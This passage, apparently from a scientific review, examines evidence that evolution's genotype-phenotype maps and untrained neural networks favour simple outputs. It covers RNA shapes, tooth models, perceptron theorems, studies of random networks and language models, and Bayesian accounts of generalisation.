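They then added selection to the population of 500 described above. Only three phenotypes could survive: the starting one, a fitter one that mutations produced often, and a still fitter one that they produced rarely. The researchers varied the fitness advantages of the last two and ran 1,000 simulations for each combination. In every combination, the fittest phenotype was unlikely to appear before the first takeover, so it was unlikely to take over first. Selection still ensured that one of the two fitter phenotypes took over, and the rare one did so most often when its advantage was much larger than the other's.

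These simulations show that a frequent phenotype can beat a fitter one, but not how often this happens in nature. The researchers chose a population with few mutations, and no single mutation led from the frequent phenotype to the fittest one. The simulations also tested the effect of frequency, not simplicity.

A phenotype's overall frequency is also an imperfect predictor of how often mutations produce it. The frequent phenotype had about 16 times as many genotypes as the rare one, but mutations from the starting phenotype produced it about 50 times as often. For another starting phenotype, 99.997 per cent of all phenotypes were more than one mutation away. A phenotype with only two genotypes has at most 36 possible mutations, which is too few for a strong bias.

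### RNA shapes in nature

Researchers can compare the products of real evolution with random sampling by studying non-coding RNA. These molecules do not carry instructions for making proteins but do other jobs in the cell, for which their shape matters. *The Ascent of the Abundant* (2008) proposed that evolution favours abundant RNA shapes even when they are not optimal. It tested this indirectly, using the fact that shapes with long unbroken stems tend to be abundant.

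*Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* (Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2021) describes a more direct comparison from 2015, which took natural RNAs of 20 to 126 bases from the fRNAdb database and estimated how many sequences fold into each one's structure. The distribution of this number was closely similar for natural RNAs and random sequences, as were the distributions of the number of stems and of robustness to mutation. Giving every possible structure an equal chance produced very different distributions. The study could not compare how common individual structures are, because exact structures rarely occur more than once in the database.

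To make that comparison, Dingle and colleagues grouped structures into broader shapes, which record how stems and loops are nested but not their lengths. They used the Vienna package to fold both random sequences and natural ones from the RNAcentral database. The last column of the table gives the correlation, across shapes, between log frequency in nature and log frequency in the random sample.

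| Length (bases) | Possible shapes (approx.) | Shapes found in nature | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10^4 | 18 | 0.92 |
| 55 | 10^7 | 63 | 0.93 |
| 70 | 10^6 | 16 | 0.94 |
| 85 | 10^8 | 25 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 10^9 | 35 | 0.95 |
| 126 | 10^12 | 68 | 0.92 |

The number of possible shapes drops between 55 and 70 bases because the researchers used broader categories for the longer molecules. Depending on the length, a thousand to a million random sequences were enough to find essentially all the natural shapes. Martin and colleagues add that all 68 natural shapes of 126-base molecules are among the 96 most frequent.

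The same program folded both sets of sequences, so any errors that favour certain shapes would affect both. Dingle and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with Rfam, a database that infers structures by aligning related sequences, and got similar results. A database also reflects what biologists choose to study. For example, the shape of transfer RNA, which helps to build proteins, is more common in RNAcentral than random sampling predicts, probably because it has attracted so much research. Dingle and colleagues argue that if biases of this kind were strong throughout the database, it would not agree so closely with random sampling.

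Despite this agreement, selection must have picked out the sequences that work, because a random sequence with the right shape is unlikely to do a molecule's job. *Random and Natural Non-Coding RNA Have Similar Structural Motif Patterns* also reports that natural and random structures differ slightly in their numbers of bulges, loops and bonds. But selection has left little trace on how common the broad shapes are.

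Dingle and colleagues conclude that the ultimate cause of the pattern is bias in the variation that mutations produce, not natural selection. This is plausible, but the correlation does not show that fitter, rarer shapes were possible and failed to arise. Perhaps the common shapes are good enough. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that small differences in structure may matter little for function, in which case selection would have done little to favour rare shapes. Common shapes also tend to be robust to mutation, so fewer of their offspring lose the shape. At high mutation rates, this gives them an advantage after they appear, which would add to any advantage from appearing first. Separating these explanations would require measuring how well molecules with rare shapes can do the same jobs.

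### Predicting what a mutation produces

The simplicity-bias bound does not depend on a population's starting point, but the conditional complexity K(y|x) does. K(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when the computer already has x. For example, if x is `abb`, a very short program can print `abbabbabb` by copying x three times. K(y|x) is low if y is simple or if y resembles x.

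Dingle, Novev and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting phenotype transition probabilities via conditional algorithmic probability approximations*, derived a bound on the probability that a random mutation turns phenotype x into phenotype y:

P(x→y) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(y|x)−b).

They estimate K̃(y|x) by compressing x followed by y and subtracting the compressed length of x alone. As with the original bound, the map must be simple, and the probability of y can fall far below the limit. The phenotype most similar to x is x itself, so the bound allows a high probability that a mutation leaves the phenotype unchanged. Biologists do observe this robustness, but an upper limit can't guarantee it.

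For the first test, the researchers chose a random RNA structure of 40 bases, generated many sequences that fold into it, and made one random mutation in each. The predicted limit, with a = 1 and b = 0, was close to the fitted one, with a = 1.1 and b = 0. The complexity of the new structure alone predicted the probabilities poorly. They also used conditional complexity to guess which of two new structures was more likely, and were right 86 per cent of the time for pairs drawn by random mutation and 79 per cent when every structure had the same chance of being in a pair.

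The second test used a stretch of 20 amino acids from an antibody that neutralises the virus that causes COVID-19. Its phenotype was a string that records whether each amino acid belongs to a helix, a sheet or a coil. The conditional complexity had a success rate of 79 per cent. The complexity of y alone did almost as well, at 77 per cent, probably because the starting structure was a very simple string of three sheet positions and 17 coil positions.

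A stricter baseline than a coin toss would be to count how many positions differ between x and y, which requires no information theory.

*Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (2025) extends the tests to five more maps. For each starting phenotype, the researchers applied a conditional version of the three levels that Hamzi and Dingle used for the logistic map. The loosest level, a general fall in probability as complexity rises, held for 95 per cent of starting phenotypes in a circadian model and 88 per cent in a matrix map. It held for only 39 per cent in a small polyomino model with 22 shapes. In a simplified model of protein folding it held for 49 per cent, and the researchers call the evidence there inconclusive. The researchers rarely predicted the slope correctly.

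The matrix map is the most informative case. It is a smaller version of the random matrix map that Dingle and colleagues tested in 2018, with 15 input bits and entries of −1, 0 or 1. As in the earlier map, random inputs do not favour simple outputs. Mutations, however, favour outputs with low conditional complexity, although the average correlation is weak, at −0.21. The researchers suggest that the matrix is too complex for the map to show ordinary simplicity bias, but that the map is still far from a random assignment of outputs to inputs. The matrix has only 225 entries, whereas a random assignment would take roughly 490,000 bits to specify.

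The map's arithmetic may explain this more directly. Each output bit depends on whether a sum is positive. Flipping one input bit changes each of the 15 sums by at most 1 and leaves about a third of them unchanged. Most output bits therefore stay the same, so the new output resembles the old one, however complex both are. Conditional bias can arise simply because small changes to the input cause small changes to the output, so it is not by itself evidence that a map is biased toward simple outputs.

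### Growing teeth on a computer

The 2025 paper also tests a model of how seal teeth develop. The model simulates interacting genes, cells and mechanical forces, and its output is the folded surface of a tooth. The researchers measured a tooth's complexity by counting either its cusps (the raised points on its surface) or the patches of surface that face in different directions.

The researchers sampled 19,000 combinations of the model's parameters across realistic ranges. The logarithm of a tooth's frequency fell almost linearly with its number of cusps, except that single-cusp teeth were even more common than this trend predicts. They then started from parameter settings that reproduce real seal teeth and made 19,000 mutants of each, changing one parameter at a time. For 92 per cent of the starting teeth, mutants with higher conditional complexity were less common, whichever measure they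 used.

Using the patch count, they defined a mutant's conditional complexity as the smaller of its own count and the difference between its count and its parent's. Like K(y|x), this measure is low when the mutant is simple or similar to its parent, but it does not involve compression. Two very different teeth with the same number of patches would have a conditional complexity of zero. The researchers also explain the result without information theory. A complex tooth requires many finely tuned parameters, and its development can fail in many ways. In experiments on real teeth, as in the model, disrupting development is more likely to simplify a tooth than to make it more complex.

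### When selection overrules arrival

The bias need not affect the outcome if variation is plentiful. In the example of 500,000 individuals, the fitter phenotype won although mutations produced it 50 times less often than its rival. Selection can also lead a population to a very rare phenotype through intermediate ones. Martin and colleagues examined a beetle-shaped biomorph that only four of the 46 million genotypes produce. One of the shortest routes to it from a dot takes 13 mutations, with about 18 possible mutations at each step, so the chance of following that exact route at random is about 5 × 10^(−17). But if each step increases fitness, selection preserves the progress, and a population can reach the beetle fairly quickly.

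Variation can be plentiful for some phenotypes and absent for others. A population with a billion mutations per generation would take a million generations, on average, to produce a phenotype that arises from one mutation in 10^15. When frequencies differ this much, a larger population exposes more phenotypes to selection, but the rarest remain out of reach. Evolving a phenotype in steps also requires every intermediate form to arise in time and to be useful, or at least harmless. Neutral mutations can help by letting a population drift to genotypes that are one mutation away from other phenotypes. Srivastava and colleagues describe simulations in which the redundancy and robustness of such maps made the fittest phenotype easier to reach, even when the other phenotypes had random fitness values.

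Some biologists object to the idea of bias itself. According to the 2025 paper, Isaac Salazar-Ciudad argues that development produces what it produces, and that it makes no sense to imagine other forms and then be surprised that they don't appear. The researchers reply that by "bias" they mean only the unequal distribution of phenotypes that results when all mutations are equally likely. That definition makes the claim testable, but it does not show that the bias determines the course of evolution.

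The evidence from evolutionary history is mixed. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2025 model of leaf development in which a bias towards simpler leaves could explain trends in the family tree of plants without selection. But mammalian teeth have become more complex in most lineages, although mutations tend to simplify them. The 2025 paper attributes this increase to diet and the need for upper and lower teeth to fit together, and suggests that the bias may still slow such increases. Some evidence indicates that complex molars took unusually long to evolve, but rates of evolution also depend on factors such as body size and are hard to compare.

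## Do untrained neural networks compute simple functions?

A neural network's prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that the network computes the function f when its weights are chosen at random. For a small network, researchers can estimate P(f) by drawing random weights many times and counting how often each output string appears.

### Ten billion random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues first claimed that this prior favours simple functions. Their network takes seven binary digits as input and has two hidden layers, the layers between input and output, with 40 neurons each. Each hidden neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU. The researchers checked that the network can compute almost all of the 2^128 functions of seven binary digits, so a shortage of complex functions in a random sample would not mean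 that the network cannot compute them.

If all these functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10^(−39), and the chance that any two of ten billion random networks computed the same function would be less than one in 10^18. But in the actual samples of ten million to ten billion networks, some functions appeared many times. Their frequencies covered as many orders of magnitude as samples of this size can reveal. The pattern was much the same whether the weights came from a normal or a uniform distribution, and whether the spread was wider or narrower.

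Valle Pérez and colleagues also estimate that P(f) varies over 39 orders of magnitude. They extrapolated this range by assuming that the regular decline among the most common functions, a form of Zipf's law, continues down to the rarest. They couldn't measure it directly because ten billion draws are too few to detect probabilities below 10^(−10).

To test for simplicity, they drew 100 million networks and calculated the Lempel–Ziv complexity of each 128-bit string. All the high-probability functions had low complexity. The trend was similar when they measured complexity by the number of operations in a short logical formula for the function, or by how often changing an input digit changes the output. They omitted functions that appeared only once from their plots, because a single appearance can greatly overstate a function's probability.

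As with RNA, the sample misses nearly all the rare outputs, but it would almost certainly have included any complex function whose probability was one in ten million.

The researchers then varied the number of hidden layers from zero to eight, with a million draws for each network. Going from no hidden layers to two made complex functions more common, most likely because a network without hidden layers can't compute most of them. Adding more layers made the sampled functions simpler again.

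Counting how often random networks produce each set of labels does not work for realistic networks. If a network sorts 1,000 photographs into two classes, there are 2^1,000 possible sets of labels, and random networks will practically never produce the same complex set twice. Valle Pérez and colleagues instead used the fact that a very wide network with random weights behaves as a Gaussian process, meaning that its outputs on any fixed set of inputs follow a joint bell-curve distribution. The probability of each set of labels can be approximated from that distribution.

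They applied this to a convolutional network, a type designed for images, and 1,000 photographs from CIFAR10. They drew 250 random settings of the weights and measured the complexity of each resulting set of labels by the share of images that have a close neighbour with a different label. The more complex sets had lower estimated probabilities. This evidence is less direct than that from the small network, because they had compared the approximation with actual counts for only ten images at a time, where the two agreed closely. For 1,000 images, two ways of calculating the approximation differed by up to about 10 per cent in the logarithm of the probability, which is a factor of ten billion for a probability of 10^(−100).

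### A network with an exact answer

The coding argument doesn't establish that a given network has any bias. In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved that the simplest kind of network, the perceptron, is biased. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. Many perceptrons also add a constant to the sum, called the bias term, but the theorem is about perceptrons without one. The weights can come from any distribution in which flipping the sign of a weight leaves its probability unchanged, such as a bell curve centred on zero.

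Let T be the number of inputs for which the perceptron outputs 1. With n binary digits there are 2^n inputs, and the theorem is

P(T = t) = 2^(−n) for every whole number t from 0 to 2^n − 1.

A random perceptron with seven inputs is therefore exactly as likely to output 1 for none of the 128 combinations as for 64 of them. It can't output 1 for all 128, because seven zeros always give a sum of zero and so an output of 0.

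The proof draws each weight in two steps, first its size and then its sign. Suppose a perceptron has three inputs and weights of size 1, 2 and 4. The eight ways to choose the signs are equally likely. If each choice gives a different value of T from 0 to 7, each value has probability 1/8.

For example, if the weights are 1, −2 and 4, the positive weights add up to 5. The perceptron's sum for any input is 5 minus the sizes of the positive weights that the input switches off and the negative weights that it switches on. The input 011 switches off the 1 and switches on the −2, so its sum is 5 − (1 + 2) = 2. Each of the eight inputs subtracts a different combination of 1, 2 and 4, so the amounts subtracted are the whole numbers from 0 to 7. The output is 1 exactly when the amount subtracted is less than 5, which is true for five of the inputs, so T = 5.

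Changing the signs changes the sum of the positive weights, and so the number of totals below it, which means each choice of signs gives a different value of T. This holds for any number of inputs and any sizes, as long as no two sets have the same total. For weights drawn from a bell curve, the probability that two sets have the same total is zero.

When every value of T is equally likely, there is a strong bias towards individual functions with very few or very many 1s, because far more functions have a middling number. With five inputs, a perceptron can compute one function with no 1s, five with a single 1 and 370 with sixteen 1s. The function that is always 0 has a probability of 1/32. The 370 functions with sixteen 1s have the same probability in total, so each has a probability of 1/11,840 on average.

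The theorem concerns the balance between 0s and 1s in a function's outputs, which is related to simplicity but not the same thing. A function with very few 1s has a short logical formula listing the inputs that produce them. With seven inputs, any function with at most two 1s or at most two 0s needs no more than 13 logical operations. A random perceptron computes such a function about 4 per cent of the time, although only about one in 2 × 10^34 of all seven-input functions is of this kind.

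The function that copies one of its inputs is perfectly balanced, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to be common. Yet perceptrons are biased towards it, unlike Fink's layered Boolean machines. With five inputs, the copying function is about three times as probable as the average function with sixteen 1s when the weights come from a uniform distribution, and about ten times as probable when they come from a bell curve. Perceptrons are therefore also biased towards simple functions among those with the same number of 1s, but the strength of this second bias depends on the weight distribution.

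Adding a bias term drawn from a wide enough distribution makes the constant functions, "always 0" and "always 1", more common. Adding hidden layers has a similar effect. The entropy of a function's outputs is highest when 0s and 1s are equally common. Mingard and colleagues proved that in infinitely wide ReLU networks without bias terms, an extra layer never raises the average entropy and usually lowers it. As they added more layers, nearly all random networks computed one of the two constant functions. Such a strong preference for constant functions is of little use for learning, since a constant function gives every input the same output.

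They also found an exception to the usual preference for unbalanced functions. When the inputs are written as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, every input has an opposite, and a perceptron without a bias term gives opposite inputs opposite outputs. Exactly half the outputs are then 1s, whatever the weights, so the entropy is always at its maximum. Adding hidden layers or a bias term restores the preference. Mingard and colleagues regard the exception as a quirk of this perceptron's symmetry, but relabelling the inputs still changed the prior greatly.

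### Waves, polynomials and compression

The networks in these experiments had binary outputs, and nearly all of them used ReLU. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Nicolicioiu et al., 2024) examined random networks with many other designs and a continuous output. Most of these networks take two numbers between −1 and 1 as input and give one number as output. Evaluating such a network on a 64 × 64 grid and treating each output as a shade of grey turns its function into a picture. A simple function looks like a smooth gradient, while a very complex one looks like television static.

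They measured the complexity of these pictures in three ways. The first, Fourier analysis, expresses the function as a sum of waves. Here a wave's frequency is the number of times it rises and falls across the picture, which has nothing to do with how often random weights produce the function. If |c_k| is the strength of the wave with frequency k, the complexity is the average frequency, weighted by strength:

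C_Fourier = Σ k|c_k| / Σ |c_k|.

For example, a function with a wave of strength 3 at frequency 2 and a wave of strength 1 at frequency 10 has a complexity of (6 + 10)/4 = 4. A function with a single wave of frequency 4 has the same complexity, so the measure doesn't distinguish a mixture of slow and fast waves from medium ones. The researchers checked that the waves in their random networks cluster around one range of frequencies, which makes the average a fair summary of them.

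The second measure replaces the waves with Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family of curves that have more bends as their order increases. Complexity is again a weighted average, now of the polynomials' orders. A surface with many ripples needs higher orders than a straight slope, which needs only the lowest.

For the third measure, they rounded the 4,096 outputs to ten levels, read them off column by column and applied Lempel–Ziv compression. The complexity is the number of dictionary entries the compression program creates. The three measures agreed closely across the random networks.

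### The choice of activation function

Teney and colleagues varied the number of layers, the size of the weights, and the activation function, which is the rule that a neuron applies to the sum of its weighted inputs. They drew the weights uniformly from a standard range for initializing networks before training, and then from ranges several times as wide.

| Activation function | Output for a sum z | Complexity of random networks |
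|---|---|---|
| ReLU | z if positive, otherwise 0 | Low for every depth and weight size tested |
| GELU, Swish, SELU | Smooth relatives of ReLU | Low, rising slightly with depth or larger weights |
| Tanh | An S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 | Rises steeply with depth and larger weights |
| Gaussian | A bell-shaped bump, e^(−z²/2) | Rises steeply with depth and larger weights |
| Sine | sin z | Rises steeply with depth and larger weights |

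The difference between ReLU and the last three follows from their shapes. Doubling the input of a ReLU neuron doubles its output. Without bias terms, doubling all the weights therefore only multiplies the network's output by a constant, which leaves the pattern in the picture unchanged. In a sine network, doubling the weights of the first layer doubles the frequency of its waves. In a tanh network, larger weights turn gentle slopes into sharp steps. With large enough weights, tanh networks enter a regime that physicists call chaotic. Mingard and colleagues say this regime explains an earlier report of networks with no apparent simplicity bias.

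Teney and colleagues conclude that networks do not have a general bias towards simplicity. They argue that each architecture is biased towards a particular level of complexity, which can be high and which random weights produce with very high probability. They support this with simulations, mostly of small networks, but do not prove it. Many of the weights that made tanh, Gaussian and sine networks complex were larger than the weights normally used at the start of training, although signals inside a trained network can become large enough to have the same effect.

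This result is consistent with the simplicity-bias bound, which limits the probability of each individual function but not the complexity of a typical randomly drawn function. For ReLU networks, Teney and colleagues found a stronger bias than the bound implies, because virtually every random network they sampled computed a simple function.

Other components also affect complexity. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals in a layer to a standard size, almost removed the effect of larger weights. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the activation function. These connections kept complexity low for all the activation functions, even in deep networks. Gating, which multiplies signals together, raised complexity even with ReLU. The number of neurons per layer did not affect complexity.

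The researchers also designed a network with no preference among frequencies. It adds up waves of every frequency with random strengths, and its pictures look like static. Gradient descent can still train it, so not every trainable network has a preference for simple functions.

By these measures, depth does not affect the complexity of the functions that ReLU networks compute, whereas Mingard and colleagues found that it pushes the networks towards constant functions. These findings can both be true because Mingard and colleagues recorded only whether the output was above zero. A deep network whose output varied slightly but stayed on one side of zero for every input would count as constant. The compression measure rescales each function's output range to span the ten levels, so it registers even slight variation.

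Training makes a few weights much larger than the rest, so trained weights do not look like the random draws used in these experiments. To test whether this matters, the supplement to *Neural Redshift* trained networks to reproduce a photograph, with a pixel's position as the input and its brightness as the output, and then shuffled the trained weights within each layer. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the weights but destroys their arrangement. ReLU networks went back to computing simple functions, so the complexity they had gained in training depended on the exact arrangement of the weights, and the simplicity of random ReLU networks does not depend on drawing weights of the sizes that engineers use at the start of training. Networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine neurons kept some of the complexity they had gained.

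The picture method is impractical for networks with many inputs, because a grid with 64 points in each of ten directions has about 10^18 points. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, instead examine a network only along straight lines between pairs of examples from the data. They fit Chebyshev polynomials to the network's output along each line. The "effective degree" is the sum of the polynomials' orders, each weighted by that polynomial's strength in the fit, averaged over many lines.

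They applied this measure to trained networks, so their results don't show what random weights produce. Among image classifiers trained on CIFAR10 with 27 settings, those with a higher effective degree tended to have a larger gap between accuracy on the training images and on new ones. The gap correlated more strongly with effective degree than with two versions of sharpness, a common measure of how much small changes to the weights increase a network's errors. This correlation doesn't show that a low effective degree causes good generalisation, although they also report that penalising a high degree during training improved results on several tasks.

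### Language models before and after training

A language model reads a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Modern language models use the transformer architecture, which combines gating-like multiplications with layer normalisation and residual connections. Results for small networks suggest that the multiplications and the other two components have opposite effects on how simple the network's function is.

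Teney and colleagues generated text from GPT-2, an early language model, with random weights. They gave it one random token, had it repeatedly add the most probable next token until it had produced 100, and measured the Lempel–Ziv complexity of the sequence. Averaged over 1,000 random draws of the weights, the sequences were relatively simple. Replacing the model's GELU neurons with ReLU made them simpler, while tanh, sine and SELU made them more complex. Stronger signals after layer normalisation also raised complexity. Most of these effects match those in the small networks, but the researchers could not explain some irregularities in the curves for SELU, tanh and sine.

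Always choosing the most probable token does not make repetition inevitable. If each token determined the next through a completely random lookup table of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, a sequence would begin to repeat within 100 steps only about one time in ten. However, GPT-2 uses the same table of numbers to represent the tokens it reads and to score the tokens it might produce next. Together with residual connections, this could favour repeating the last token, a much narrower bias than a general one towards short descriptions.

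Earlier tests, from 2023, compared untrained and trained versions of the same model. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-2 generate sequences of ten symbols from two tokens, labelled 0 and 1. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition, so 0000000000 has a complexity of 1 and 0101010101 has a complexity of 2. Only four of the 1,024 possible sequences have a complexity of 1 or 2, and most have a much higher one.

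When the weights were redrawn at random for each sequence, the probability of a sequence fell exponentially as its complexity rose. GPT-2 with its trained weights had an even stronger bias towards simple sequences, as expected after training on text full of patterns. The untrained model also predicted the next symbol better than chance, but only in simple sequences. Since complexity here depends only on repetition, this test can't distinguish a bias towards repetition from a bias towards other kinds of simplicity.

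Goldblum and colleagues also generated 100,000 sequences of 100 symbols each from untrained GPT-2, trained GPT-2 and a uniform random source. Both models produced sequences with lower average complexity than the random source, and the difference was highly statistically significant. However, with samples this large, even a tiny difference would be significant, so the test confirms the direction of the bias but not its strength.

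Their best-known test used only trained models, in this case several sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020. They built number sequences from short formulas that combine the number 2 and the position i using addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, starting from i = 0, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest code for a formula that generates it. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell roughly exponentially as this length increased. The largest model, with 175 billion weights, gave simple sequences a higher probability than much smaller versions did.

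This probability describes GPT-3's predictions of the next numbers with its weights fixed, so it is not P(f). GPT-3 was also trained on text in which sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8 are far more common than irregular ones. It could have learned its preference for short formulas from this text, whatever the bias of its architecture. Separating the effects of training and architecture would require running the same test on untrained models. The GPT-2 experiments tested untrained models on repeated blocks of symbols, but not on arithmetic.

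## How could a bias towards simple functions make networks generalise?

The prior P(f) describes untrained networks, so it matters for learning only if it affects which function a network computes after training. The Bayesian account of how it could do so starts with guess and check, a learning method that draws random weights until the network gets every training example right.

Suppose that only three functions fit the training set S, and that random weights compute them with probabilities of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Guess and check rejects all other functions, so it returns these three about 90, 9 and 0.9 per cent of the time. In general, Bayes' rule gives the posterior, which is the probability of each function after training:

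P(f|S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits every example in S, and 0 otherwise.

P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit the training set, so it is also the chance that random weights fit it. The data rule out some functions but do not change the relative odds of those that remain, so any preference among them must come from the prior. This explanation applies to ordinary training only if gradient descent finds each function about as often as guess and check would.

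### Counting functions by complexity

The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so if each function's probability falls as 2^(−aK), their total probability scales as 2^((1−a)K). This total is the same at every complexity when a is 1 and grows as 2^(0.1K) when a is 0.9. For functions of seven binary digits, K ranges over about 128 bits, so when a is 0.9 the functions at the highest complexity together get 2^12.8, or about 7,000, times as much probability as those at the lowest.

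A rough calculation shows how training changes these totals. Suppose a is 1, the target function has a complexity of 30 bits, and the learner is trained on the correct labels for 64 of the 128 possible inputs. A function unrelated to the target matches each label with probability one half, so only about 2^(−64) of the probability at each level belongs to unrelated functions that fit all 64 labels. The target also fits, and it holds 2^(−30) of the probability at its own level, so it is about 2^34 times as probable as all the unrelated functions that fit at any one level combined. Functions that differ from the target on only a few inputs fit the labels more often, so the learner may still make some mistakes. If the target has a complexity of 100 bits, it holds only 2^(−100) of the probability at its level. The unrelated functions that fit are then more probable than the target, and the learner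 can do little better than guess on new inputs. A learner with a = 1 can therefore learn a target whose complexity is well below the number of training examples.

A slope of 0.9 would do little harm here, because a factor of 7,000 is tiny compared with 2^64. A slope of 0.5 would favour the most complex functions by a factor of 2^64, which cancels the effect of all 64 labels. This factor grows with the number of inputs, so for 10,000 images in two classes, even a slope of 0.9 favours the most complex functions by a factor of 2^1,000. A slightly weak bias can therefore ruin learning when the training set covers only a small share of the inputs.

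### A network with an adjustable bias

Earlier studies had found a bias towards simplicity in networks that generalise well, but they could not change its strength much, so some other property might have explained why the networks generalised. Mingard and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2025 study by using networks of tanh neurons, whose simplicity bias depends strongly on the standard deviation σ_w of the random weights.

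Their seven-input network has ten layers of 40 neurons. They varied σ_w from 1 to 8 and estimated the prior from 100 million random weight settings. A large σ_w puts a deep tanh network in the chaotic regime, where small differences between two inputs grow from layer to layer, whereas in the ordered regime they shrink. In the chaotic regime, similar inputs therefore get unrelated outputs, which makes the function complex.

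At σ_w = 1, where all levels of complexity had nearly the same total probability, the slope was about 1. At σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. If probability falls evenly over 128 bits, this corresponds to a slope of about 0.65, which would make the total probability at the complex end about 2^45 times that at the simple end.

The researchers then chose target functions of different complexities and trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs. They used a variant of gradient descent, stopped training once the network made no errors on those 64, and repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for each target. On simple targets, the network with σ_w = 1 made far fewer errors on the other 64 inputs than the one with σ_w = 8. The difference shrank as the targets became more complex, and both networks did badly on the most complex ones.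 An unbiased learner, which chose uniformly at random among the functions that fit the training data, did no better than chance on any target.

The network with σ_w = 1 usually found a function simpler than the target, while the network with σ_w = 8 usually found a more complex one.

Classical learning theorists recommend limiting the functions a learner can produce. To compare this with a built-in bias, Mingard and colleagues discarded every learned function above a chosen maximum complexity, this time training on 100 inputs. When the maximum was below the target's complexity, the learners usually could not fit the training set. Their errors were lowest when the maximum equalled the target's complexity. Raising it further made the unbiased learner's error grow linearly, but hardly affected the network with σ_w = 1, which rarely learned complex functions. The bias therefore served the same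 purpose as a complexity limit, but did not require knowing the right limit in advance.

### Predicting the result of training

Changing σ_w affects training as well as the prior, so the poor results at σ_w = 8 do not by themselves show that the prior caused them. Mingard and colleagues therefore tried to predict the result of training from the prior and the data alone.

A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. For m = 64, this is about 0.6 for a function that is wrong on one of the 128 inputs, but only about 0.001 for one that is wrong on 13. At each level of complexity K, the researchers averaged this probability over the five functions with the fewest errors. They multiplied the average by P(K), the total prior probability at that level:

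P(K|S) ∝ P(K) × average of (1 − ε)^m.

They compared this prediction with the complexities of the functions that trained networks had found, using 1,000 random starting points and training sets. The three targets had estimated complexities of 31.5, 66.5 and 101.5, according to Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), and the training sets contained 32, 64 or 100 examples. The prediction captured the main trends for both values of σ_w. Averaging over one function or 50 instead of five made little difference. Only P(K) differs between the two networks in this formula, so the formula's success is good evidence that the prior accounts for much of the difference in their performance.

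The prediction has two limits. Calculating each function's errors requires knowing the target, so the formula explains the result of training but could not forecast it for an unknown target. The formula also predicts how complex the learned function will be, but not how many mistakes it will make.

The preprint *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) makes a weaker claim than its published version. The preprint describes the bias as "strong enough to counteract" the growth in the number of functions. The published version changes the title from a question to a statement, and its abstract says that the bias "exactly counteracts" this growth. The earlier wording fits the evidence better, because the measured totals at σ_w = 1 are only nearly equal and depend on Lempel–Ziv estimates of complexity.

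### Larger networks and the reviewers' objections

Mingard and colleagues looked for the same pattern in networks that classify images from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained networks with two, five or ten layers of 200 neurons on 1,000 digits or 5,000 photographs until the networks made no training errors. Networks with a larger σ_w or more layers made more errors on new images.

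For the digits, the researchers measured complexity by the share of images that have a close neighbour with a different label. Random ten-layer networks produced much more complex labels at σ_w = 2 than at σ_w = 1. After training, the network with σ_w = 1 did clearly better, but its advantage shrank when corrupting 25 or 50 per cent of the labels made the target more complex. These networks are too large for the calculation that predicted the results of training on seven digits, so the image experiments show a similar pattern but do not test the formula.

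One of the study's three reviewers for *Nature Communications* dismissed a network with seven binary inputs as unrealistic and never changed their mind, according to the published *Peer Review File*. The researchers replied that physicists learn about magnetism from the Ising model, which is far simpler than any real magnet. They also said that the small network still raises the question of why networks generalise, since 2^64 functions fit its training set and it can be made to overfit. They then added an experiment with 128 binary inputs. A network with an ordinary σ_w learned simple targets but not complex ones, and networks with a slightly larger σ_w did not generalise at all. The experiment answers the complaint about the number of inputs, but not the one about the design of modern networks.

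Another reviewer supported publication but asked for statistical tests of how closely the predicted and measured complexities agreed, which the researchers added.

The most substantial objection was that existing theory might already explain generalisation. An infinitely wide network can be equivalent to a kernel method, which builds its predictions from a fixed set of patterns and learns some of them more readily than others. If a few of the favoured patterns can describe the target, the method generalises well, and theorists can calculate its error. The researchers replied that such calculations do not explain why a network's favoured patterns suit real tasks. They argued that explaining this also requires considering all the functions the network could have learned but didn't. The reviewer accepted this and recommended publication. But part of the question remains open, because a preference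 for simple functions suits real tasks only if those tasks are simple.

This reviewer also asked whether the results depended on choosing σ_w = 1. The researchers found that the total probability stays roughly equal across levels of complexity when σ_w is below 1. With ten layers, the probability starts to shift noticeably towards complex functions only when σ_w reaches about 1.5, so the effect doesn't require a finely tuned σ_w.

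### A limit on the generalisation error

The chance P(S) that random weights fit the training set, which statisticians call the marginal likelihood, also limits the error of guess and check. The limit is a PAC-Bayes bound. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", because such a bound holds with high probability rather than with certainty. Leaving out smaller terms, it is

−ln(1 − ε) ≲ −ln P(S) / m,

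where ε is the generalisation error and m the number of training examples.

Each function with an error above ε fits m random examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, so on average all such functions together contribute less than (1 − ε)^m to P(S). If P(S) is much larger than this, most of it must come from functions with smaller errors, and guess and check will probably return one of those.

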